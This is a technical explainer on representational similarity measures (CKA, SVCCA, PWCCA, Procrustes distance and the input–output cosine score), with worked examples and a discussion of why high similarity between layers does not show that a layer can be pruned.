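# What CKA and SVCCA Can and Cannot Show About Which Layers of a Neural Network Matter

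## What is a layer's representation, and what would make a layer important?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) are statistical measures that express the similarity of two layers, from the same neural network or different ones, as a single number. Researchers began using both in the late 2010s to study what neural networks learn, and have since used the scores in arguments about how many layers a network needs. If two neighbouring layers score as nearly identical, whether the network needs both depends on what a layer does and on what "needs" means.

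A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list is the next layer's input. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation.

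To study a layer, a researcher runs a fixed set of n inputs through the network and records the activations of the layer's p neurons in an n × p matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines the layer's representation as this matrix. For example, a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 neurons give a 1,000 × 512 matrix. The third row holds all the activations for the third photograph, and the fortieth column holds one neuron's responses to all thousand photographs. In language models, the rows often stand for tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text. A representation depends on the inputs as well as the layer, so different photographs would produce a different matrix for the same layer.

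Each row is also a point in a space of p dimensions, so a representation is a cloud of n points. The variance along a direction measures how widely the cloud spreads that way, and it equals the average squared distance of the points from their mean along that direction. Principal components are directions ranked by variance. The first is the direction of greatest spread, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which proposed CKA for comparing networks, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The first two principal components of an intermediate layer arranged the test images in much the same way in both networks. Principal components are ranked only by variance, regardless of which directions the later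 layers use.

Linear probes test what information someone could read off a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier to predict the correct label from one layer's activations at a time, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. But they also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and the error fell from 8% to 2% through layers whose weights were still random. So a probe can succeed where the network has learned nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it.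 A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the misuses of the method, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes it as common.

### What a residual connection changes

In the plainest design, each layer's output replaces its input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that such networks got worse when they became very deep. A plain network of 34 layers misclassified 28.5% of test photographs, against 27.9% for one of 18 layers, and it did worse even on the photographs used for training. Yet the deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one, by copying its layers and letting the extra ones pass their input along unaltered. Training did not find that solution. The remedy was a residual connection, a path that carries the layer's input x forward unchanged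 and adds it to whatever the layer computes:

output = x + f(x)

The layer now supplies only an update, f(x), and can output zero if no update is needed. With these connections, the error of the 34-layer network dropped to 25.0%. He and colleagues also observed that the learned updates were generally small.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work the same way. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as the initial encoding of the text. A layer's output is its input plus the layer's updates, so some resemblance between the two is normal in a residual network.

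The connection also changes what happens when a layer is removed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers one at a time from trained image classifiers. In a 15-layer network of the plain VGG design, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In a 110-layer residual network, they deleted f(x) but left the path for x in place, so the next layer still received x. No single deletion made a noticeable difference, except in the few blocks that shrink the image. They explain this by counting the routes from input to output. A signal can go through each residual block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one block closes half of them. The VGG network has only one route. The contrast therefore reflects the wiring as well as the layers, since a layer in a plain network can be indispensable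 simply because it is on the only route.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone calls a layer redundant on the strength of a similarity score, four different claims may be in play.

- Two layers hold similar representations: on a given set of inputs their matrices match, apart from whatever differences the chosen score ignores.
- Two layers compute similar functions: given the same input, they produce similar outputs.
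- A layer is necessary for a behaviour: ablating it, which means removing it or overwriting its activations, destroys the behaviour.
- A layer is redundant for a behaviour: ablating it leaves the behaviour intact, because nothing depends on the layer or because other parts of the network make up for the loss.

Two successive layers can produce almost the same representation while doing entirely different things. Suppose the residual stream for some input is (10, 0, 0), one layer adds (0, 1, 0), and the next adds (0, 0, 1). The stream's state is then (10, 1, 0) after the first layer and (10, 1, 1) after the second. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the cosine between each state and the next is 0.995, but the cosine between the two updates is 0.

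In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) objects on these grounds to using CKA to measure whether layers are interchangeable. His test copies one layer's weights into another layer's place and measures how much the model's predictions change. This test provides evidence about function because it runs one layer on the other's input.

Necessity and redundancy are claims about cause, so they call for an intervention. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance that an ablation destroys:

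necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation ÷ performance before)

A layer's necessity depends on which performance is measured, because the same layers can be nearly redundant for one task and necessary for another. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted whole layers from the language model Llama2-7B, removing about 27% of its parameters. Its score fell from 45.4 to 44.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, and from 19.4 to 0.67 on XSum, a summarisation test. By the formula, the deleted layers together have a necessity of 0.03 for MMLU and 0.97 for XSum. The 0.03 somewhat understates the loss, since guessing earns about 25 on four-option questions. Measured from that baseline, the loss is nearer 7%.

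For language models, the usual general-purpose behaviour to test is predicting text, and the usual measure is perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity is convenient because it can be computed on any text. But because it is an average, it hardly changes when a model loses a skill that matters for only a small share of the tokens.

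A layer's importance depends on the inputs as much as on the behaviour being measured. When Garcia overwrote layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium in turn, each with a copy of the other, the predictions changed very little on average. The mean divergence over 100 prompts was 0.036, where 0 means identical predictions, but on the worst prompt it was 0.25, about seven times as much. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) scores every layer separately on mathematical and non-mathematical tasks, which allows for a layer that does little in one domain and more in the other.

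A layer's measured importance also depends on how it is removed. An experimenter can delete a layer but keep its residual path, or replace its activations with zeros, their average value or noise. Garcia adds options such as swapping two layers or averaging their weights, and reports that averaging can do orders of magnitude more damage than swapping the same pair. The result also depends on how much of the layer is removed. Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only its attention module raised it to 7.65 and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Calling that layer necessary is true but imprecise, since nearly all of the damage comes from removing the MLP.

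Finally, a claim that a layer is important should state whether the rest of the network may be retrained after the layer is removed. *SimDiff* (2026), a study of layer pruning, reports that models that have lost layers recover well with minimal fine-tuning. Performance after retraining is what matters to an engineer who wants a smaller model, but not to someone who wants to know how the present model works, because the retrained network is a different one. A complete claim would be, for example, that deleting layer 20 of this model, with the residual path in place and no retraining, raises perplexity on these texts by less than 5%.

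### The step from similarity to unimportance

The inference in question goes: this layer's output resembles its input, so the layer does little, so it can be ignored.

People who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, are the most open about inferring that a layer matters little if it barely changes its input. Men and colleagues score each layer by one minus the cosine between its input and output, averaged over tokens. They write that a low score suggests the layer makes minimal changes and is "therefore less important", and their method deletes the lowest-scoring layers. *QTALE* (2026) states the same reasoning as a general rule: if a layer's output is sufficiently similar to its input, removing the layer has little effect on the final prediction. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found early layers of the model LLaDA-8B almost identical over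 stretches of more than 15, interpreted this as redundancy, and reports that those layers do tolerate heavier pruning. *SimDiff* calls cosine similarity a "widely accepted standard" for finding redundant layers, though it goes on to criticise the practice.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, have reasoned in a similar way. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) notes that they have often inferred redundancy from similar representations in adjacent layers, and warns that high similarity need not mean repeated computation. In a careful early study, Kornblith and colleagues built a plain convolutional network eight times deeper than their baseline and used CKA to show that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a probe on each layer, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.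 Together, these results are better evidence that the later layers did not refine the representation than similarity alone would be. They do not show that those layers could be removed, because a layer that refines nothing may still be needed to pass the signal on. This network had no residual connections, and in the plain network that Veit and colleagues tested, deleting any layer destroyed its performance.

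Auditors, who examine models for hidden or dangerous behaviour, also have a motive to reason this way, because they must decide which of many layers to inspect closely. This is more a risk than a documented practice. Barez and colleagues describe SVCCA and CKA as tools for comparing models, not as grounds for leaving a layer out of an inspection.

Much of the scores' appeal is that they take little compute. They need no labels and no training, only forward passes, in which the model runs from input to output as in ordinary use. One run over some text yields a score for every layer. Testing by removal takes a new evaluation for each layer, and testing every group of layers is impractical because a 32-layer model has more than ten million different sets of eight. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) reports that in language models adapted to accept speech, the pattern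 of distances between layers was nearly the same for spoken input as for text. It concludes that one can pick the layers to prune from forward passes over text, before training the speech model.

The inference also has some support. If a layer's update were exactly zero on every input, deleting it from a residual network would change nothing. In the experiments of Men and colleagues, deleting layers with low scores tended to do little damage. Perplexity after deleting a single layer tended to be higher when that layer's score was higher, and removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama2-13B lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2. But a small update, unlike a zero update, has a small effect only if the later layers do not amplify it or depend on it, and comparing one layer's input with its output gives no information about the later layers.

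## How do SVCCA and CKA reduce two layers to one number?

A cosine between a layer's input and its output makes sense in a residual stream, where the layer adds its update to the same list of neurons. In most other comparisons, the neurons of one layer have no counterparts in the other. The layers may differ in width, and two networks trained from different starting weights may spread the same information over different neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared two small networks trained on the same toy task and found that their most active neurons responded quite differently. SVCCA searches for the combinations of neurons that match best, and in this example the matched pairs were almost identical, apart from sign. CKA avoids this search by comparing how each layer relates the inputs to one another.

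Both methods compare two representations, X with p₁ columns and Y with p₂ columns, recorded on the same n inputs in the same order. They first centre X and Y by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. This moves each cloud of points to the origin without changing its shape. The formulas below for CCA, CKA and their variants assume that X and Y are already centred.

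A small example shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose that four inputs differ in two properties, s and t, each of which is either +1 or −1. Two layers with two neurons each respond as follows:

X = (10s, 10t)

Y = (10s, t)

Both layers encode both properties, but Y encodes t at a tenth of the scale. X puts the four inputs at the corners of a square with sides of 20, and Y puts them at the corners of a rectangle 20 long and 2 wide. CCA and SVCCA give this pair the maximum score of 1, while CKA gives it about 0.71.

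### SVCCA: matching directions

The core of SVCCA is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method. CCA looks for a weighted combination of X's neurons, Xa, and a weighted combination of Y's neurons, Yb, that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = the largest value of corr(Xa, Yb) over all weights a and b

This is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the pair of combinations with the next highest correlation, ρ₂, among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has as many pairs as the smaller layer has directions. The result is a list of correlations between 0 and 1.

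*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes how to compute the pairs without a search. The algorithm first stretches or shrinks each cloud until it spreads equally in every direction, which erases all information about which directions had more variance. A single matrix decomposition then gives all the pairs and their correlations.

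In the example, the neurons carrying s correlate perfectly. So do the neurons carrying t and 10t, because multiplying a signal by 10 doesn't change its correlation with another. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and CCA gives the square and the thin rectangle a mean score of 1, the same as it would give two identical shapes.

SVCCA adds a filtering step that relies on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a product of three:

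X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, and the square of each is proportional to the variance along its component. Each column of U holds the positions of the n inputs along one component, rescaled to length 1. The whole procedure is then:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Take the SVD of each.
3. In each layer, keep the fewest top components that together account for 99% of the variance, and discard the rest.
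4. Run CCA on what remains.
5. Average the correlations over c, the number of directions in the smaller of the two reduced layers.

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) ÷ c

Not all published scores use this method. Klabunde and colleagues list the mean of the squared correlations as an equally standard summary. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) keep the top ten components of each representation, regardless of how much of the variance they explain.

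Raghu and colleagues justify the filtering with a thought experiment. Layer A has 50 directions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are useful but different. CCA returns the same list for A and B as for A and C: fifty correlations of 1. If the noise in B is faint, the SVD removes it, leaving B with 50 directions and C with 200. However, this difference appears only in the number of directions kept. The final score divides by the size of the smaller layer, which is 50 in both cases, so A scores 1 against both B and C.

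The same thing happens in the four-input example. In Y, the variance is 100 along s and 1 along t, so s alone accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, and step 3 discards t. In X, each property accounts for half the variance, so step 3 keeps both. Y is now the smaller layer, and its one direction, s, is matched perfectly in X, so the average correlation is 1. CCA and SVCCA both give a score of 1, but CCA does so by counting the faint t in Y as fully as s, whereas SVCCA deletes t from Y and does not lower the score for its absence.

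The 99% rule is ambiguous. The main text of *SVCCA* describes the 99% as a share of variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, which in Y are 10 and 1. By the appendix formula, s accounts for 10/11, or 91%, so t is kept. Both rules give X and Y a score of 1, but they can give quite different scores for other pairs.

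Filtering by variance also relies on low-variance directions being mostly noise. To support this, Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. But SVCCA had ranked those directions by how well they matched a second network trained on the same task. The result therefore shows that a few shared directions were enough for that task, but not that low-variance directions in general do nothing.

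Before comparing convolutional layers, the analyst has to decide what counts as a neuron, because each layer applies the same c filters at every position of an h × w grid. When comparing two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treat each grid position as a separate data point, which gives c neurons and many rows. When comparing different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they treat every filter at every position as its own neuron. With 10,000 images, a 32 × 32 grid and 64 filters, the first choice gives a matrix of about 10 million rows and 64 columns, and the second gives one of 10,000 rows and 65,536 columns. Plain CCA cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, so it is useless on the second matrix.

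### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues developed it after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They separated the 100 directions that had settled earliest from the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon stopped resembling its earlier state. They interpreted the first group as signal and the second as noise, and concluded that a plain mean, which weights both equally, typically understates how similar two networks are.

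Each canonical correlation ρᵢ comes with a canonical variable hᵢ, the list of values that the chosen combination of X's neurons takes on the n inputs, rescaled to length 1. PWCCA weights ρᵢ by how much of X's activity lies along hᵢ:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ ÷ Σᵢ αᵢ

The weights make no difference for X and Y, because both correlations are 1, but they matter when some correlations are low. Let a third layer be Z = (10s, st), where st is the product of the two properties. Y and Z share a strong s, but their faint neurons carry t and st, which are uncorrelated over the four inputs. The canonical correlations of Y and Z are therefore 1 and 0, with a plain mean of 0.5. PWCCA weights them 10 to 1, in proportion to the standard deviations, and gives 10/11, or 0.91. SVCCA gives 1 if the 99% refers to variance, because it discards both faint neurons, and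 0.5 if it refers to the sum of singular values, because it keeps them.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic data with known proportions of shared signal and unshared noise. As the share of noise directions grew, the plain mean dropped sharply and PWCCA stayed largely steady, with SVCCA in between. This supports using PWCCA to recover shared structure when the noise directions are known. In a real network, however, the formula weights directions by size, whereas the training experiment sorted them by stability. Morcos and colleagues state as a hypothesis that larger directions are more important to the representation.

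PWCCA also depends on which layer supplies the weights. X and Z again have correlations of 1 and 0. With weights from X, where s and t are equally strong, the score is 0.5. With weights from Z, where s is ten times stronger than st, it is 0.91. Kornblith and colleagues explain this asymmetry by showing that PWCCA is close to linear regression. Squaring both the correlations and the dot products in the weights turns the formula into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Z can explain, and that share can change when X and Z swap roles.

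### CKA: comparing how inputs relate to one another

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of inputs is within X, does the same within Y, and compares the two sets of similarities, without trying to pair up directions. Neuroscientists had long used this approach to compare brain areas and even species, whose neurons also lack counterparts. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks partly because it matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks far better than the CCA-based scores did.

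After centring, linear CKA computes two n × n matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive if the two inputs lie far from the centre in the same direction, negative if they lie on opposite sides, and zero if they lie at right angles. In the four-input example there are only four kinds of entry, each occurring four times:

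| Pair of inputs | Dot product in X | Dot product in Y |
|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 200 | 101 |
| Same s, different t | 0 | 99 |
| Different s, same t | 0 | −99 |
| Both different | −200 | −101 |

Two inputs that differ only in t have nearly identical representations in Y but orthogonal representations in X.

CKA then treats each matrix as a list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists. It multiplies the matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Here the sum is 4 × (200 × 101 + 200 × 101) = 161,600 and the lengths are 565.7 and 400.0, so the CKA score is 161,600 ÷ (565.7 × 400.0), or about 0.71.

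The same number can come from comparing neurons instead of inputs. Write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, the entry-by-entry sum for XXᵀ and YYᵀ always equals ‖YᵀX‖², so that

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one Y neuron with one X neuron over all the inputs. In the example, only the matching neurons have nonzero products, 400 for s and 40 for t, and 400² + 40² is again 161,600. This version often takes much less computation. With 10,000 inputs and layers of 512 neurons, each input-by-input matrix has 100 million entries, while each neuron-by-neuron matrix has about 262,000.

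The word "kernel" refers to any function that measures the similarity of two inputs, of which the dot product is the simplest. For a general kernel, K and L hold its values for every pair of inputs, and the entry-by-entry comparison becomes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) ÷ (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centring matrix, where 1 is a column of n ones. Statisticians designed HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Dividing by the two square roots keeps CKA between 0 and 1 and removes the effect of overall scale. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, had earlier used centred alignment to learn a good kernel for a prediction task.

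The main alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. The kernel is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and a smaller σ makes the score depend more on nearby inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear kernel by default.

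The standard HSIC formula can overstate agreement in small samples. Every input has a positive dot product with itself in both layers, so the diagonals of K and L always add to the apparent agreement, even when the layers are unrelated. In the four-input example, the diagonal contributes half of the 161,600. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the standard estimator can inflate scores for similar reasons, and that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance only if the estimator is unbiased. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used an unbiased estimator, which sets the diagonals to zero and adds correction terms. Because its expected value doesn't depend on batch size, they could compute CKA from batches of 256 images.

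Kang and colleagues show that sampling only a few of a layer's neurons has the opposite effect, making CKA and CCA systematically understate the similarity of the full layers. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, because researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network. The choice of inputs matters in any setting. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score computed from a finite set of inputs applies only to the representations of those inputs, unless they are rich enough to determine the rest.

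### How variance enters CKA

Most of CKA's behaviour follows from a third way of writing it, which uses principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th component, and let uᵢ be the positions of the inputs along that component, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. The SVD splits each similarity matrix into a sum with one term per component:

XXᵀ = n Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ  and  YYᵀ = n Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

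Multiplying uᵢuᵢᵀ by vⱼvⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up gives (uᵢ · vⱼ)². The factors of n cancel, which leaves

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² ÷ (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) × √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the overlap between component i of X and component j of Y. Because uᵢ and vⱼ are centred and have length 1, it equals the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two components. It is 1 if the components order and space the inputs identically, up to a change of sign, and 0 if the positions are uncorrelated. CKA adds up these overlaps for every pair of components, weighting each by the product of the two components' variances.

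CCA uses the same overlaps without the weights. Kornblith and colleagues show that, if X is the narrower layer, its mean squared canonical correlation is

R² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² ÷ p₁

A component with a millionth of the variance therefore counts as much in CCA as the largest one.

In the example, the variances are 100 and 100 in X and 100 and 1 in Y. The overlap is 1 for s with s and for t with t, and 0 otherwise. (X has no unique principal components, because its two variances are equal, but the sum is the same for any choice.) The formula gives

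CKA = (100 × 100 + 100 × 1) ÷ (√(100² + 100²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10,100 ÷ 14,143 = 0.71

Of the 10,100 in the numerator, t contributes 100, or 1%. If Y did not encode t at all, the score would fall only from 0.714 to 0.707, so encoding t in both layers barely raises it. The score is below 1 because half of X's variance lies along t and almost none of Y's does. Y and Z have a CKA of 0.9999, even though each has a neuron that the other lacks entirely. Those neurons have little effect on the score because their variance is so small.

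CKA gives large components more weight than their share of the variance, because it multiplies a shared component's variance in one layer by its variance in the other. Suppose two layers are identical, with one component holding 90% of the variance and ten others holding 1% each. The large component contributes 0.9², or 0.81, to the numerator, and each small one contributes 0.0001, so the large component accounts for 99.9% of the score. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the first component of each layer holds nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to the squared alignment of those two components.

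SVCCA and PWCCA also favour high-variance directions, but in different ways. SVCCA drops directions below a variance cut-off and counts the rest equally. PWCCA gives directions graded weights, but takes those weights from only one of the two layers. CKA uses graded weights from both layers and needs no threshold or matrix decomposition. None of the three weightings accounts for what the next layer does with a direction.

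### Procrustes distance

Two other measures recur in work on layer importance. The first, Procrustes distance, asks how closely one cloud of points can fit over the other if one may rotate or reflect it but not stretch it. With Q standing for any rotation or reflection, the squared distance is

d² = the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖² over all Q = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖M‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of M. The second form follows from expanding the square. The first two terms do not depend on Q, and the best rotation makes the third as large as it can be. Researchers usually centre both clouds first, and often rescale them so that ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ equal 1. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, do both, after which d² lies between 0 for a perfect fit and 2.

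The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squares of these same singular values. Procrustes distance adds them up unsquared, so smaller directions count for more. For X and Y the singular values are 400 and 40, so the property t supplies 9% of the sum but only 1% of the sum of squares. After rescaling, d² is 0.45 for X and Y and 0.02 for Y and Z. The value for Y and Z is about 200 times the amount by which their CKA falls short of 1, which is 0.0001. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity once scale is removed, which limits how far the two measures can disagree.

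*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) explains that Procrustes distance, unlike one minus CKA, is also a distance in the mathematical sense. In particular, the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z, which makes it safer to chain comparisons over many layers.

Rescaling the activations first can change the result considerably. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they rescale. One of its tests is how well a measure separates models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones. With the language model BERT and a set of film reviews, the version without rescaling scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect separation, and the version with rescaling scored 0.49. In this case the overall size of the activations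 evidently carried information about how the models had been trained.

### The input–output cosine score

The second measure is the one that pruning methods use to rank layers. Men and colleagues call it Block Influence. If xₖ is the vector for token k on entering a layer and yₖ the vector for the same token on leaving it, then

cosine score = average over tokens of [1 − (xₖ · yₖ) ÷ (‖xₖ‖ ‖yₖ‖)]

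A score of 0 means the layer leaves every vector's direction unchanged, and a score of 1 means it turns vectors, on average, at right angles to their original direction. Versions differ slightly in how they average. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) average within each text first and then across texts, so a long text counts no more than a short one.

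CKA is also a cosine, taken between two centred similarity matrices that are each read as one long vector. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, includes a proof of this. The cosine score compares each token's vector only with its own later version. CKA instead compares the arrangement of all the tokens before the layer with their arrangement after it, without directly matching any vector to its later version.

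Either measure can therefore show a large change when the other shows none. Suppose a layer rotates every vector in X by 90 degrees, from (10s, 10t) to (−10t, 10s). Each output vector is perpendicular to its input, so the cosine score is 1. But the four vectors still form the same square, so the CKA between input and output is also 1, which means no change on the CKA scale.

The reverse can happen because the cosine score does not centre the vectors. If a layer takes X as its input and produces Y, the cosine score is 0.23. If we add a third neuron that is always at 100 to both representations, the layer turns (10s, 10t, 100) into (10s, t, 100). It still flattens the square into a thin rectangle, and the CKA is still 0.71, because centring removes the constant. But the constant accounts for most of every vector's length, so the cosine score drops to 0.004.

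Real language models have something like this constant. Their activation vectors tend to point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the cosine between neighbouring layers was very high throughout the models it examined, often close to 1, and attributed this to anisotropy. A high cosine between layers in such a model may reflect what all the tokens have in common more than how little the layer changes the differences between them.

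## Which differences between representations do the scores miss?

Some changes to a representation, called invariances, leave a similarity score exactly as it was. For example, multiplying every activation by ten has no effect on CKA. Other changes move a score only in the third or fourth decimal place, where few people would notice. Either kind of change can alter something that the rest of the network depends on.

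### Changes that leave a score exactly as it was

Klabunde and colleagues group the relevant changes to a representation by type. An invertible linear map replaces the neurons with weighted combinations of them, from which another linear map can recover the originals. It can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another. Rotations and reflections, which include reordering the neurons, are the invertible linear maps that preserve every distance between the inputs' representations. Uniform scaling multiplies everything by the same positive number. Adding a constant vector shifts all the representations without changing the distances between them.

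The table below combines their list with a similar one by Kornblith and colleagues. "Yes" means the score stays the same when either layer undergoes the change.

| Score | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
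| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | Only with rescaling | Only with centring |

The condition on SVCCA comes from its variance filter. Take the layers X = (10s, 10t) and Y = (10s, t) from the four-input example, and compare each with a layer (10s, 10st). SVCCA gives Y a score of 1 because the filter removes the low-variance t and keeps only the shared s. Multiplying t by ten turns Y into X. The filter then keeps t, which correlates with nothing in the other layer, so the score drops to 0.5. Plain CCA gives 0.5 in both cases.

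PWCCA can change even under a rotation, because each of its weights is a sum of absolute values over neurons. A signal of size 10 on one neuron adds 10 to a weight. If a rotation spreads the same signal evenly over two neurons, each adds about 7.07, for a total of 14.14.

### Should a score ignore linear maps?

Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should ignore invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo them. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W is its weights, β its constant offsets, and σ its nonlinear function. If we replace X with XA, for some invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XAA⁻¹W = XW, so the output is the same for every input. In the example, a next layer that receives Y instead of X only needs a weight ten times larger on Y's second neuron.

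Kornblith and colleagues object that such maps affect training. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, progresses fastest along directions of high variance. A linear layer trained on Y would learn to use s about 100 times faster than t, because their variances are 100 and 1, while one trained on X would learn to use both at the same speed. If training stops early, the two layers can compute different functions. Rotations don't cause this problem, because they preserve all the dot products between inputs, and a network whose starting weights favour no direction trains just as well on rotated activations. CKA scores therefore don't change under rotation or uniform scaling, but they do depend on the relative scale of different directions.

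Differences in scale between neurons can reflect real structure in a network. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared their attention and MLP modules just after the network rescales each neuron separately. CKA showed a consistent checkerboard pattern across networks, with each type of module resembling others of its type. CCA could not show this pattern because rescaling individual neurons never changes a CCA score.

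But sensitivity to scale can also make CKA misleading. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function while the linear CKA between their representations approaches zero, and that duplicating neurons is enough to cause this. For example, suppose one layer holds 100 copies of s and one of t, and another holds one copy of s and 100 of t. The next layer could compute the same things from either, but the CKA between them is only 0.02.

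Neither argument shows whether a trained network needs a layer. The actual next layer may not undo a map just because some possible next layer could, and the speed of learning no longer matters once training has ended. In a trained network, rotating one layer's activations without changing the next layer's weights would usually ruin the output, even though the CKA between the original and rotated activations is exactly 1. Shifting the activations by a constant can also ruin the output. If the next layer's neurons respond only when their total input is positive, a large enough shift can silence them all. CKA and CCA miss this shift because both centre the activations before comparing them.

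### Why CCA fails on wide layers

Ignoring all invertible linear maps also has a mathematical consequence. Kornblith and colleagues prove the following theorem. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others and requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a score s ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument, then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

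The proof uses an invertible matrix that maps X to Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent vectors in p dimensions, so we can add p − n rows below them to make an invertible square matrix X′. We can extend Y to Y′ in the same way. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

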